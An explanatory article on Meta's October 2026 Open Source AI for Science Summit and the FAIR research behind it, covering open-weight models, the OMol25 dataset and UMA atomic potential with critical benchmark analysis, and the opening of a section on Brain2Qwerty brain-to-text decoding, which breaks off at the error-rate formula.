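# Meta's Open Source AI for Science Summit of October 2026 and the research behind it

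## The summit and its host

The Open Source AI for Science Summit was a two-day meeting in Menlo Park, California, in October 2026. It was hosted by FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), the basic-research laboratory of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The meeting covered what scientists in healthcare, neuroscience, chemistry, materials science and mathematics can do with open AI models, meaning models that people outside the company can download and run themselves.

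Meta published highlights of the meeting on its research blog in November. In a press release the same month, *Researchers Are Using Meta's Open-Weight AI Models to Transform Medicine*, Meta describes three medical projects, at Louisiana State University, the Rothschild Foundation Hospital in Paris and Columbia University, and says it interviewed the researchers at the summit. At least some of the guests were therefore outside scientists who build on Meta's models. The release does not list speakers or sessions or report any announcements from the two days, so it does not show which of Meta's projects in chemistry, materials or mathematics anyone presented in Menlo Park. Meta's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026), a post about six mathematics papers, came out on 2 October and fits the theme well, but that does not establish that the papers were on the programme.

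### What makes a model open

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. During training, software runs the model on an example, measures how far off the output is, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

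An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A large example is Muse Spark Open, a model for coding and multi-step tasks that Meta released in the same month as the summit. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. At two bytes per weight, all the weights would fill about 1.6 terabytes, so a laboratory needs suitable hardware as well as permission to download them. Meta advertises the model as running on Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, a high-end desktop computer, which presumably means storing each weight in less than two bytes.

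Downloadable models often come without their training data, and their licences may restrict how people use them. The term "open source" in the summit's name is therefore slightly loose. Open source software is code that anyone may read, change and reuse. Since 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, has also asked developers of AI systems for a detailed account of the data used to train them. In the November release, Meta mostly uses the more accurate term "open-weight" for the models themselves.

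Several of the relevant models are foundation models, large models that a developer trains once on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. Meta (2026) uses the term for two image models, SAM 3 and DINOv3, in an article about work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. SAM, short for Segment Anything Model, marks which pixels in a picture belong to an object that the user selects by clicking on it or, in SAM 3, by entering a word such as "corgi".

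DINO turns a picture into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the picture inside the model. Pictures with similar content get similar lists, so a researcher can group or classify thousands of images by comparing the numbers. DINO is trained by self-supervised learning, which uses data without human labels such as "dog" or "tumour". In outline, the training software cuts two different crops out of one photograph and adjusts the model's weights until both crops produce nearly the same output. A model that gave every picture the same output would also meet this goal, so the method needs a step that keeps the outputs spread out. Training without labels saves a lot of work in medicine, where busy doctors would otherwise have to write them.

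Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. Chan's *Open Science Community Harnessing the Power of Open-Source AI* gives the example of MedSAM, which Bo Wang developed from SAM to analyse medical images and flag possible cancer in lymph nodes. SAM had learned mostly from everyday photographs, so Wang's team trained it further on medical scans. This is far cheaper than training a new model from scratch, and the team could do it on its own because it had SAM's weights.

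The last term, benchmark, means a fixed set of test problems with known answers, which developers use to score and compare models. Benchmarks are convenient because anyone can mark the result, but what they can show is limited. In the post on the mathematics papers, Meta reports that its models had reached gold-medal level in five high-school Olympiad competitions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, then points out that every competition problem already has a solution, whereas open research has no answer key. A high score is a reason to try a model on an unsolved problem, but a chemist can't tell from it whether the model will be right about a molecule that nobody has measured.

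### FAIR

Facebook, now Meta, founded FAIR in 2013. *Enabling Scientific Breakthroughs with Open Source AI Releases* (Lauter, 2025), a set of slides for a University of Texas System symposium on AI in healthcare, lists FAIR laboratories in Menlo Park, Seattle, New York, Montreal, Pittsburgh, Paris and London. Kristin Lauter was then a senior director at FAIR, so the slides are FAIR's own account of its record.

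FAIR's most influential release is probably PyTorch, a tool for building models, from 2016. A researcher writes a model as ordinary Python code. PyTorch records each arithmetic step and uses that record to work out how every weight should change to reduce the error, a calculation that people once had to derive by hand for each new design. labindex, an online directory of AI laboratories, calls it the dominant framework for deep learning. Meta moved PyTorch's governance to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in September 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. PyTorch is open source in the full, older sense, since the code is the whole product and anyone may change it.

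The models came later, and Lauter's slides give figures for their use as of May 2025. Llama, Meta's family of language models, had a billion downloads. DINOv2 had 2.4 million downloads and about 4,000 citations in research papers, and SAM had about 7,000 citations. Citations look like a better guide to scientific use than downloads, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly and a download need not lead to any research. Llama had some 400 times as many downloads as DINOv2, yet a DINO model appears in all three medical projects in Meta's November 2026 release and Llama appears in none of them.

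Lauter's slides also show that FAIR had already worked in four of the 2026 summit's five fields. They cover health, neuroscience and drug discovery, along with a series of chemistry datasets, dating from 2021 to 2025, on catalysts, porous solids, other materials and molecules. Mathematics, the fifth field, does not appear on the slides.

In mid-2025, Meta gathered its AI teams, including FAIR, into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division's best-known product is the Muse family of language models. The first, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It works with images as well as text and can use software tools, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Meta credits the Muse models to the division as a whole, while SAM, DINO, the chemistry models and the brain-recording work come from FAIR's own research. The summit's subject, Meta's open models for science, therefore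 includes work from both FAIR, which has published research for over a decade, and a rather different operation that builds general-purpose assistants.

The leadership has changed too. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director and later Meta's chief AI scientist, left in November 2025, according to labindex. The same directory lists Rob Fergus as FAIR's director since May 2025. Fergus had helped to found FAIR and then worked at Google DeepMind. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta appointed Dawn Song vice president of AI research in June 2026. It is not clear whether her job includes running FAIR.

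### From Austin to Menlo Park

Meta had held one summit of this kind before, in Austin, Texas. Chan calls it the company's "inaugural Open Source AI Summit for Advancing Scientific Discovery" and says scientists and academics gathered for discussions, workshops and demonstrations. Chan's article appeared on the website of the AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, so it too is an insider's view.

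The date of the Austin summit is uncertain. Chan's undated article describes it only as recent. The article mentions Open Molecules 2025, a dataset of quantum-mechanical calculations on molecules that FAIR released on 14 May 2025 (Meta, *Sharing new breakthroughs and artifacts supporting molecular property prediction*, 2025). The article can hardly be much older than that, so the summit most likely took place in the spring or summer of 2025.

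Chan's examples focus mainly on medicine and Llama. At UTHealth Houston, a system named AIChat used Llama to support teaching and research while keeping patients' health information secure. At the Mayo Clinic, Wei Liu developed RadOnc-GPT, a Llama-based model for planning radiation treatment. Outside medicine, Meta had worked with two US Department of Energy laboratories, Lawrence Berkeley and Los Alamos, on designing molecules and materials. Chan also names scientific literature, clinical trials and robotics as promising areas. It is uncertain whether each of these projects was on the programme in Austin, since Chan offers them only as examples of the field.

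By October 2026, Muse had replaced Llama. The Louisiana State project in Meta's November release runs on a model named Muse Glimmer, alongside SAM 3 and DINOv3. Meta had also gone back to releasing the weights of new models in August 2026, as *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported in Fortune. The summit's five fields now included mathematics and neuroscience, neither of which Chan's article mentions. The change for neuroscience was mostly in how prominently Meta listed it, because FAIR had been publishing on the brain since at least 2022. Mathematics looks like a real addition, and it came with the Muse models.

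In late October 2026 Meta also announced $2 million in grants, and access to its latest models, for five American institutions: Caltech, UTHealth Houston, Indiana University, Louisiana State University and Ohio State's medical school. The grants average $400,000 each, which is useful to a research group but very little for Meta. The computing that Meta puts into shared datasets may well be worth more to science. According to Chan, Open Molecules 2025 took six billion hours of computing. Even at one cent an hour, a low guess, that would come to $60 million.

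Many of the partners are the same, though. UTHealth Houston appears in Chan's article and again in the 2026 grants. The Rothschild Foundation Hospital, one of the three institutions in the November release, had already worked with FAIR on a study of how people acquire language, part of the May 2025 batch. Berkeley helped make Open Molecules 2025 and was using Meta's image models on X-ray data by July 2026. Meta presents all this as a growing community around its open models. It may be one, but most of its visible members are institutions that have a direct arrangement with the company. These accounts would not include someone who downloaded DINOv3 without telling anyone and got no useful results.

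### What a host's own account can establish

The highlights post is selective in the same way. A company summarizing its own event picks the projects that went well, quotes guests who are on good terms with it, and has no reason to dwell on projects that failed. The post is good evidence that the meeting took place, that a named person attended, and that Meta wants the public to associate a given project with its models, but it is very weak evidence of whether the project works.

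In the headline of its November release, Meta says researchers are using its models "to Transform Medicine". But near the end it describes all of the featured work as "early-stage", and its descriptions of the individual projects repeatedly use phrases such as "will aim to" and "could one day". Meta deserves credit for this careful wording, which is more reliable than the headline.

The public record of the summit comes from Meta, its host, and there seems to be no independent report. WebWire, a press release distribution service, carried the November text, but its copy adds nothing to Meta's. A speaker, a university or a hospital may well have posted a notice that attracted little attention.

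The research does not depend on the summit for its credibility, and much of it is open to inspection in a way that the meeting is not. The evidence behind it differs a great deal from field to field, as does the part that openness could play in checking it:

- In chemistry and materials science it consists mainly of benchmark scores, for models that predict how atoms behave. Anyone with the weights and the test set can run the test again.
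- In neuroscience there are experiments on volunteers, who typed sentences while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Sharing code and data lets others redo the analysis. Repeating the experiment takes a scanner and new volunteers.
- Vision models such as DINO and SAM have image studies behind them, on cells, tissue and X-ray scans, and some use in working laboratories. Here a lot depends on whether a model that does well on one hospital's or one microscope's images also does well on another's.
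- In mathematics there are published proofs. A reader can check a proof line by line without access to any model, so the openness of the model matters much less for whether the result is right.
- For most of the medical projects with funded partners there are only reports, from Meta or from the partners themselves, of work that is still under way.

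## Benchmark tests: models that predict how atoms behave

Much of what a chemist wants to know about a molecule or a crystal depends on how much energy it has when its atoms are arranged in a particular way. Atoms tend to settle into arrangements with low energy. To a first approximation, a drug sticks to a protein if the two have less energy bound together than apart. A reaction is slow when the atoms must pass through a high-energy arrangement to form the products. The energy needed to get from the starting materials to that arrangement is called the reaction barrier.

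The energy depends on the electrons, and quantum mechanics can be solved exactly only for the smallest molecules. The standard approximation is density functional theory (DFT), which works with the electron density, the concentration of electrons at each point in space, instead of following every electron separately. A DFT program starts with a guess at the density, calculates how electrons would arrange themselves in the electric field of that density and the nuclei, uses the result as its next guess, and repeats until the density stops changing. One term in the energy has no known exact formula, so chemists choose among many approximations, known as functionals, and the choice affects the answer. FAIR's data on crystals mostly use a functional named PBE. Its data on molecules use ωB97M-V, which is more accurate for molecules but takes far more computation.

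DFT is slow. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) write in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* that the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. Doubling the size of a molecule therefore makes the calculation take about eight times as long, and going from 50 atoms to 350 makes it take more than 300 times as long. Few chemists can run DFT on more than a few hundred atoms. Following even a small group of atoms over time takes a lot of computing, because every step of the motion needs a new calculation.

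### Energy, force and motion

A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model that imitates DFT. It takes the same input, namely the position and element of every atom and sometimes the total charge and spin, and its output is an estimate of the energy that DFT would give. Developers train it on a large stock of finished DFT calculations. To simulate a molecule, software then repeats four steps:

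1. It feeds the positions of the atoms into the model and gets the energy E.
2. It works out how E would change if each atom moved slightly. The force on an atom is the negative gradient of E, F = −dE/dx, so it points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest.
3. It moves each atom a little. To find the resting shape, it moves the atoms along the forces. To follow their motion in time, it applies Newton's law that acceleration is force divided by mass.
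4. It goes back to the first step with the new positions.

A simple example is two atoms joined by a spring with a natural length of 1.00 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom) and a stiffness of 30 electronvolts (eV) per square ångström. The energy at distance r is E = ½ × 30 × (r − 1.00)². When the atoms are 1.10 ångströms apart, E is 0.15 eV. The slope of the energy is 30 × 0.10 = 3 eV per ångström, which is the size of the force pulling the atoms together. If the software moves each atom 0.01 ångströms for every eV per ångström of force, each moves in by 0.03 ångströms and the distance falls to 1.04. E is now 0.024 eV and the force is 1.2 eV per ångström. The next round brings the distance to 1.016, and the atoms soon settle at 1.00. With a real potential, the software runs the same loop on thousands of atoms, using a neural network with millions of weights instead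 of the spring formula.

A typical time step is one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a nanosecond of motion takes a million steps. Small errors in the forces can add up over that many steps. Some models output the forces directly instead of calculating them from the slope of the energy. This is faster, but the forces may not match the energy, so a simulated liquid may slowly heat up for no physical reason.

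### The datasets

FAIR started with catalysts. Open Catalyst 2020 contains DFT calculations for more than a million combinations of a solid surface and a small molecule resting on it. *The Open Catalyst 2022 (OC22) Dataset and Challenges for Oxide Electrocatalysts* (Tran, Lan and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to metal oxides. Open DAC 2023 covers metal-organic frameworks, porous solids that might capture carbon dioxide directly from air. Open Materials 2024 has more than 110 million calculations on inorganic materials, according to the website of FAIR Chemistry, the FAIR group that produces these datasets.

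Open Molecules 2025, or OMol25, extended the series to molecules. FAIR and Berkeley Lab led the project, and the team included scientists from six universities, two companies and two national laboratories. At its release the dataset had more than 100 million calculations. The current version of the paper by Levine and colleagues reports over 140 million, on about 83 million distinct molecular systems, which took 6.6 billion core-hours in total. A core-hour is one processor core working for an hour, so a single core would have needed about 750,000 years. Nearly all of the calculations ran on Meta's own servers when the machines would otherwise have been idle, so Meta probably paid much less than the market price for the computing.

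The dataset covers four areas of chemistry, and the team needed different tricks to get realistic structures in each:

- For biomolecules, it took measured structures of proteins, DNA and RNA and cut out the pocket around a drug molecule or a metal ion. A whole protein is far too big for DFT.
- For metal complexes, in which a metal atom sits among attached molecules, a program named Architector assembled random combinations of metals and attachments.
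- For electrolytes, the salty liquids inside batteries and living cells, the team simulated the liquid with cheap approximate methods and then cut out each ion with its surroundings.
- For small molecules, it recalculated several older public datasets at the new, higher standard and added reactions and unusual charged forms.

The structures have 50 atoms on average and 350 at most. Most earlier collections held only neutral organic molecules with fewer than 50 atoms. Levine and colleagues also listed gaps, including polymers and the radioactive elements after bismuth. FAIR and two national laboratories have since added polymers. *The Open Polymers 2026 (OPoly26) Dataset and Evaluations* (Levine, Liesen and colleagues, 2025) describes 6.35 million further calculations on pieces of polymer, in a form compatible with OMol25.

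### How UMA works

UMA, short for Universal Model for Atoms, is FAIR's attempt to cover all of this with one potential. FAIR released it together with OMol25. In *UMA* (2025), Wood, Dzamba and colleagues describe training it on 459 million examples from five datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Training examples (millions) | Average number of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Catalyst 2020, extended | Small molecules on surfaces | 229 | 77 |
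| Open Materials 2024 | Inorganic materials | 101 | 19 |
| Open Molecules 2025 (early portion) | Molecules | 76 | 52 |
| Open DAC 2025 | Porous solids for carbon capture | 29 | 178 |
| Open Molecular Crystals 2025 | Crystals made of organic molecules | 25 | 130 |

UMA is a graph neural network in which each point is an atom and links join neighbouring atoms. Each atom starts with an embedding that depends only on its element. In every layer, each atom receives a message from each neighbour within 6 ångströms. The network computes the message from the neighbour's embedding and the distance and direction between the two atoms, and uses it to update the receiving atom's embedding. After one layer, an atom's embedding reflects its neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. The small version of UMA has four layers and the medium version has ten. A final block turns the embeddings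 into an energy. UMA's equations ensure that rotating a molecule leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it, so UMA does not have to learn this from examples.

Much of the model's speed comes from the 6-ångström limit. The number of neighbours per atom stays about the same however large the system is, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. The limit also causes errors. In an example from Wood and colleagues, the model treats a molecule 7 ångströms above a catalyst as if the catalyst's surface were not there.

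Combining the datasets is a problem because each uses its own DFT settings, so the same atoms in the same positions can have several "correct" energies. To solve this, FAIR added an input, called the task, that specifies which dataset's settings the model should imitate. The user chooses the task, along with the total charge and spin. In Meta's online demonstration, for instance, a visitor uploads a structure, chooses a task and gets back the energy, forces and stress.

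One network also needs a lot of weights to fit such varied chemistry, and more weights normally mean slower simulations. UMA avoids most of the slowdown with a "mixture of linear experts". Where an ordinary network multiplies its input x by one table of weights W, UMA has several tables, 32 in the first small and medium models, and blends their outputs:

y = α₁W₁x + α₂W₂x + … = (α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …)x

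Merging the experts first, as on the right-hand side, gives the same result with less computation. For example, suppose two experts are the single numbers 2 and 5, with shares of 0.25 and 0.75. Running both on an input of 10 gives 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 50 = 42.5. Merging them first gives a single weight of 4.25, and 4.25 × 10 is also 42.5. The shares α depend on the elements present, the charge, the spin and the task, which all stay the same while the atoms move. The software can therefore merge the experts once, before the simulation begins, and use the merged weights for millions of steps. UMA-M, the medium model, has 1.4 billion weights, but only about 50 million are active in any one simulation. The experts matter most in small models. A small network trained on all five datasets did worse than separate networks trained on one each, but with experts it did about as well.

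On a single Nvidia H100 processor, the original small model, UMA-S, runs 16 steps a second for 1,000 atoms, which simulates about 1.4 nanoseconds of motion a day. It can hold 100,000 atoms in memory, though each step then takes around ten seconds. Meta told the news site Semafor that UMA gets the same result as DFT 10,000 times faster. That is believable, since Wood and colleagues describe a fall from hours to less than a second, but the ratio depends on the size of the system. DFT's computing time rises with the cube of that size, while UMA's rises in proportion to it, so the speedup is small for a water molecule and enormous for a piece of protein.

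Training UMA-M took about 130,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is around $400,000. A well-funded research group could conceivably afford this, but not the DFT calculations behind the model. FAIR published UMA's weights under a licence with some restrictions.

### What the scores mean

The usual score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the model's energy and the DFT energy on structures that developers kept out of the training data. Chemists often give it in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). The traditional threshold for "chemical accuracy" is 1 kcal/mol, or about 43 millielectronvolts (meV).

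Small errors in a reaction's barrier cause large errors in its predicted rate, because the rate is proportional to exp(−barrier/RT). Here R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, and RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. An error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier therefore changes the predicted rate by a factor of exp(1/0.59), or about 5.4, and an error of 2 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of nearly 30.

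Wood and colleagues list an approximate target for practical use next to each of their results. The table gives mean absolute errors in meV for the medium model and for UMA-S-1.2, an improved small model that FAIR added to the paper in March 2026.

| Test | UMA-S-1.2 | UMA-M-1.1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic crystals, per atom | 17.4 | 18.2 | 10–20 |
| Alloys of many metals, per atom | 17.2 | 21.9 | 10–20 |
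| Binding to catalysts, unfamiliar surface and molecule | 64.5 | 45.5 | 100 |
| Molecules with formulas absent from the training data | 44.2 | 59.9 | 43 |
| Metal sites in proteins | 78.9 | 55.0 | 43 |
| Molecular crystals, per atom | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1–3 |
| Binding to unfamiliar porous solids | 302.5 | 294.1 | 100 |

The errors for catalysts are well within the target, and those for crystals are roughly at it. The error for porous solids clearly misses the target, at 300 meV, or about 7 kcal/mol. That is probably too large for choosing between two similar carbon-capture materials, although it is slightly better than the previous best model's 316 meV.

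A barrier is the difference between two total energies, so if a model is wrong by the same amount in both, the error cancels. Levine and colleagues therefore also tested energy differences that chemists use. For the relative energies of different shapes of one molecule, UMA-S-1.2 has an error of 0.09 kcal/mol, which is excellent. For the attraction between a drug-like molecule and a protein pocket, its error is 1.54 kcal/mol, compared with 0.45 kcal/mol for GemNet-OC, an older design trained on the same data with a longer reach of 12 ångströms.

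The errors are much larger when the number of electrons or their spin changes. UMA-S-1.2 is off by 4.08 kcal/mol for adding or removing an electron, and by 5.69 kcal/mol for switching a metal atom between spin states, which differ in how many of its electrons are unpaired. Many catalysts and enzymes rely on this kind of change at a metal atom. An error of 5.69 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier would make the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 15,000. Levine and colleagues found that larger models helped only modestly with spin, and concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem.

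### Tests by outsiders

Because the weights are open, people outside FAIR can choose their own tests. The most thorough outside test so far covers alloys and was run by Hart, of Brigham Young University, and Pursley, of a US national security site in Kansas City. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026), they tested fourteen potentials, including UMA, on 1.45 million ordered metallic structures. They scored the models against AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the models had trained on.

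They first measured how closely DFT calculations agree with each other. AFLOW and two other databases contain many of the same crystals, calculated with the same functional but different technical settings. For a typical structure, the databases differ by 6 to 8 meV per atom, but a few very large disagreements raise the average to between 16 and 30 meV per atom. Testing a model against such a database can't show that it is more accurate than this, so zero error is not a meaningful goal.

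UMA was one of a group of models with average errors of 28 to 36 meV per atom, all trained on FAIR's Open Materials data or closely related sets. Most models from the previous generation had errors between 52 and 127 meV per atom. After Hart and Pursley corrected for differences in how each source sets the energies of the pure elements, the best model agreed with AFLOW as closely as an independent DFT database does, and the next four were only 2 to 7 meV per atom behind. This is strong evidence, from people with no stake in Meta's success, that the better potentials have become nearly as good as DFT for ordinary alloys.

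In the same study, another FAIR model, eqV2, led by 7 meV per atom, mostly because of how the test was set up. Each test started from AFLOW's own finished geometry and let the model move the atoms to minimize the energy it predicted. eqV2, which outputs forces directly, produced forces so close to zero that the atoms barely moved. Hart and Pursley were therefore in effect scoring it on AFLOW's geometry, while the other thirteen models drifted away from it. With every model on the same geometry, the lead shrank to 0.4 meV per atom. Hart and Pursley also point out that Matbench Discovery, the best-known leaderboard for crystals, uses the DFT conventions of the Materials Project database, which many of the models were trained on, so it partly measures how closely a model reproduces its training data. UMA-M has one of the best scores there, after FAIR fine-tuned it on data with matching settings.

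In molecular chemistry, FAIR's models often compete with models trained on FAIR's own data. In *MACE-POLAR-1*, Batatia, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on OMol25 and added an explicit calculation of the electric forces between distant atoms, which a model with a 6-ångström cutoff leaves out. They report a fourfold improvement over short-range models on the binding of molecules to proteins. Batatia also helped make OMol25, so the competition is partly between collaborators. FAIR has worked on the same weakness. On a test that pulls molecules more than 6 ångströms apart, the small UMA model's error fell from 4.49 kcal/mol in version 1.1 to 0.74 in version 1.2.

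*Radial Kernel Attention for Global Feature Exchange* (2026) presents a polymer model with 20 million weights that outperforms UMA-S-1.2 and its successor, UMA-S-1.2.1, which each have 291 million. On the OPoly26 test, its force errors are 28% lower than UMA's, and its errors in energy per atom are 6% and 11% lower. The difference in size is less impressive than it looks, because only about 6 million of UMA-S-1.2's weights are active at a time. The new model also specializes in polymers, while UMA is a general model, although UMA's training included the polymer data too.

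Other groups simply want to use UMA, and check it on their own problem first. *Molecular dynamics with a first-principles-validated universal machine-learning potential reveals dynamic elementary processes* (2026) studies how atoms move on gallium nitride, a semiconductor. The researchers ran a conventional DFT simulation for 1.5 picoseconds, then recalculated the energies of 751 snapshots with UMA and compared the results. They then ran a simulation with UMA for 150 picoseconds, a hundred times longer. This seems a sensible way to use such a model, although the long run may reach arrangements of atoms that the comparison didn't cover.

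Some checks are weaker than they appear. *FragmentFlow* (2026), a paper on predicting the high-energy midpoints of reactions, reports that UMA's energies closely match DFT on reactions from a public dataset, Transition1x. But OMol25 includes a recalculated version of Transition1x, so UMA had most likely trained on very similar structures. The result is encouraging for small organic reactions of that kind but provides little evidence of how accurate UMA is on unfamiliar chemistry.

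Errors also vary widely around the average. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) describes PROBE, a small additional model that sorts a potential's predictions into reliable and unreliable ones. The study included MACE-OFF23, an open potential for drug-like molecules. Across about 50,000 test molecules, its predictions were off by an average of 0.14 kcal/mol for the roughly half with the smaller errors and 1.03 for the rest. A chemist with a new molecule would want to know which group it belongs to. PROBE uses the embeddings inside the potential, so it requires access to the model itself, and a company that only sold predictions over the internet would have no particular reason to share the embeddings.

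By April 2026, OMol25 was close to being a standard training dataset. *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) uses five freely available potentials to search for reaction barriers, and at least four of them were trained on OMol25.

### From DFT to the laboratory

All of the scores so far compare a model with DFT. If DFT is wrong about a substance, a model that reproduces DFT exactly will also be wrong, yet it will score perfectly. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) object to this circularity and test potentials against laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals.

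UMA completed all of its simulations without breaking down, whereas two older models failed on more than 85% of theirs. But its predicted densities were off by 5.34% on average, and Mannan and colleagues put the acceptable limit at 2 to 3%. Its stiffness predictions were much worse, with average errors of 79% for Young's modulus (resistance to stretching) and 77% for the shear modulus (resistance to twisting). Mannan and colleagues think this is because the training data contain too little of the disorder and variety of real minerals.

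The density result looks fairly solid, though some of the error probably comes from DFT, because PBE is known to make many crystals slightly too large. The stiffness result deserves more caution. Hart and Pursley also found shear moduli that tracked their reference poorly, but much of that apparent failure disappeared once they controlled for other causes. This does not refute Mannan and colleagues, because Hart and Pursley's reference was DFT on alloys rather than measurements on minerals, but it suggests that stiffness is easy to test badly. FAIR does not seem to have replied in print. On FAIR's own DFT-based benchmark, the typical error in the shear modulus fell slightly, from 9.47 gigapascals in UMA-S-1.1 to 8.59 in UMA-S-1.2.

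The developers themselves have compared a model's predictions with measurements on enzymes. In *Quantum-accurate atomistic modeling of enzyme catalysis using a machine learned potential*, a collaboration between FAIR and the University of Chicago, Gao, Shayesteh Zadeh and colleagues (2026) used eSEN-omol. This model was trained on OMol25, has the same basic design as UMA and performs similarly. The usual method treats a few dozen or a few hundred atoms around the reaction with quantum mechanics and the rest of the enzyme with cruder physics, and an expert has to choose which atoms go in each group. Gao and colleagues instead simulated the entire enzyme and the surrounding water, up to 54,000 atoms, with eSEN-omol alone. They estimate that this is about 1,000 times faster than the usual method.

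Their first enzyme, chorismate mutase, helps bacteria make two amino acids. The measured barrier for its reaction is 64.4 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), and the model predicted 75.2. In plain water, the measured barrier is 102.6 kJ/mol, and the model predicted 119.8. Gao and colleagues call the agreement reasonable for the enzyme and good for water. But reaction rates fall exponentially as the barrier rises, so the 11 kJ/mol error for the enzyme makes the predicted reaction about 75 times too slow, and the 17 kJ/mol error for water makes it about 1,000 times too slow. Because both predicted barriers are too high, the errors partly cancel when calculating how much the enzyme speeds up the reaction. The model predicts a speed-up of 32 million times, compared with a measured range of one million to ten million.

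They traced much of the error to DFT, the method that produced the model's training data. For the same reaction in a vacuum, the model's barrier was within 1 kJ/mol of DFT's, but DFT's barrier was about 10 kJ/mol higher than that of a more accurate quantum method that takes far more computation. More training data of the same kind would not fix this, so FAIR would need data from a better method for at least some reactions.

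A second enzyme, PETase, breaks down the plastic in drinks bottles. The model calculated an energy barrier of 79.0 kJ/mol for the reaction, within 1 kcal/mol of the measured 75.2 kJ/mol. The simulation also favours one side in a dispute about which of two stages of the reaction is slower. These are the best results yet for a model from this family when compared with laboratory data. But the measurements had already been published, so the team was not predicting an unknown result.

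Discovering a new material is harder still. Leaderboards score whether a model can pick out stable crystals, and a crystal counts as stable if no other substance or mixture of substances with the same overall composition has a lower energy. This helps rule out unpromising candidates, but it doesn't show how to make the crystal. The ingredients may react to form something else first, or the crystal may only form at a temperature at which one of its elements boils away. Some crystals that fail the stability test also exist. Diamond fails it at ordinary pressure because graphite has a lower energy.

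*Open Catalyst Experiments 2024 (OCx24)* (2024), from FAIR's catalyst programme, links laboratory tests of catalysts to computation. Its tables list candidates to try by composition, such as equal parts of cobalt and iron. It is hard to find a published case in which chemists used UMA to pick out a new material or drug, made it, and confirmed that it behaves as the model predicted.

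## Experiments on volunteers: decoding typed sentences from brain recordings

Brain recordings require volunteers to spend hours in a scanner, so the datasets are tiny compared with those for FAIR's chemistry models, which learn from calculations that Meta can run on its own servers. Every result also depends on who was in the scanner and what they were doing. FAIR's best-known project using brain recordings is Brain2Qwerty, which turns brain recordings of a person typing into the text they typed. The first version came out in February 2025 and the second in June 2026. FAIR also has a model for the reverse problem, TRIBE v2, which predicts how the brain will respond to a film or a story, and a software package, NeuralSet, which prepares brain recordings for AI models.

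### Recording the brain from outside and inside

Small electric currents flow through a neuron when it receives signals. If tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons do this at the same time, sensors outside the head can detect the combined current. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the resulting voltages with electrodes on the scalp. EEG is cheap and common in hospitals, but the skull conducts electricity poorly and blurs the voltages, which makes their source hard to locate.

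Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields of the same brain currents that electroencephalography (EEG) detects. These fields pass through the skull almost unchanged, so MEG gives a clearer signal than EEG. But they are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's magnetic field, so the scanner stands in a shielded room. Both methods follow brain activity millisecond by millisecond.

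Implanted electrodes sit in the brain tissue, close enough to pick up single neurons firing. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a typing implant that uses six small arrays of electrodes in each patient's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Implants record a far cleaner signal than sensors outside the head, but they require brain surgery, which can cause bleeding or infection, and they are difficult to maintain for long periods. A method that works without surgery would therefore be worth having even if it were somewhat less accurate.

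### The first version of Brain2Qwerty

For *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Lévy, Zhang and colleagues recruited 35 healthy adults at the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language in Spain, all skilled typists and native Spanish speakers. They recorded 20 participants with EEG and 20 with MEG, including five who did both. Each person typed for about an hour.

In each trial, a sentence appeared on a screen one word at a time. The volunteer waited 1.5 seconds and typed it from memory. During typing, the screen showed only a small square that turned slightly with every keystroke. The team hid the letters because people move their eyes from left to right when they watch their own text appear, and the model might have learned to use signals from those eye movements. The team also fitted the keyboard with non-magnetic springs, because an ordinary keyboard disturbs the MEG sensors.

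Brain2Qwerty then works in four steps:

1. Software cuts out half a second of signal around each keystroke, from 0.2 seconds before it to 0.3 seconds after. With 306 MEG channels and 50 samples a second, that gives 7,650 numbers per keystroke.
2. A convolutional network, which detects short patterns in the signal, turns those numbers into an embedding. One of its layers has separate weights for each volunteer, because people's brains differ.
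3. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, takes the embeddings for the whole sentence and adjusts each one in the light of the others. Its output is a probability for every possible character at every position.
4. A small language model corrects the sequence. It has learned from the Spanish Wikipedia how likely each character is to follow the ones before it.

In the last step, the software adds the logarithm of the transformer's probability for a character to five times the language model's score for it. It keeps the 30 best strings as it moves along the sentence, so later letters can correct an earlier one. If G fits the brain signal slightly better than B at the start of BENEFICIO, a string starting with G may rank first for a while, but its score drops sharply over the next few letters because GENEFICIO is not a Spanish word.

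Lévy and colleagues score the result by character error rate (CER):

CER = (substitutions + deletions + additions) ÷ number of characters in the true text

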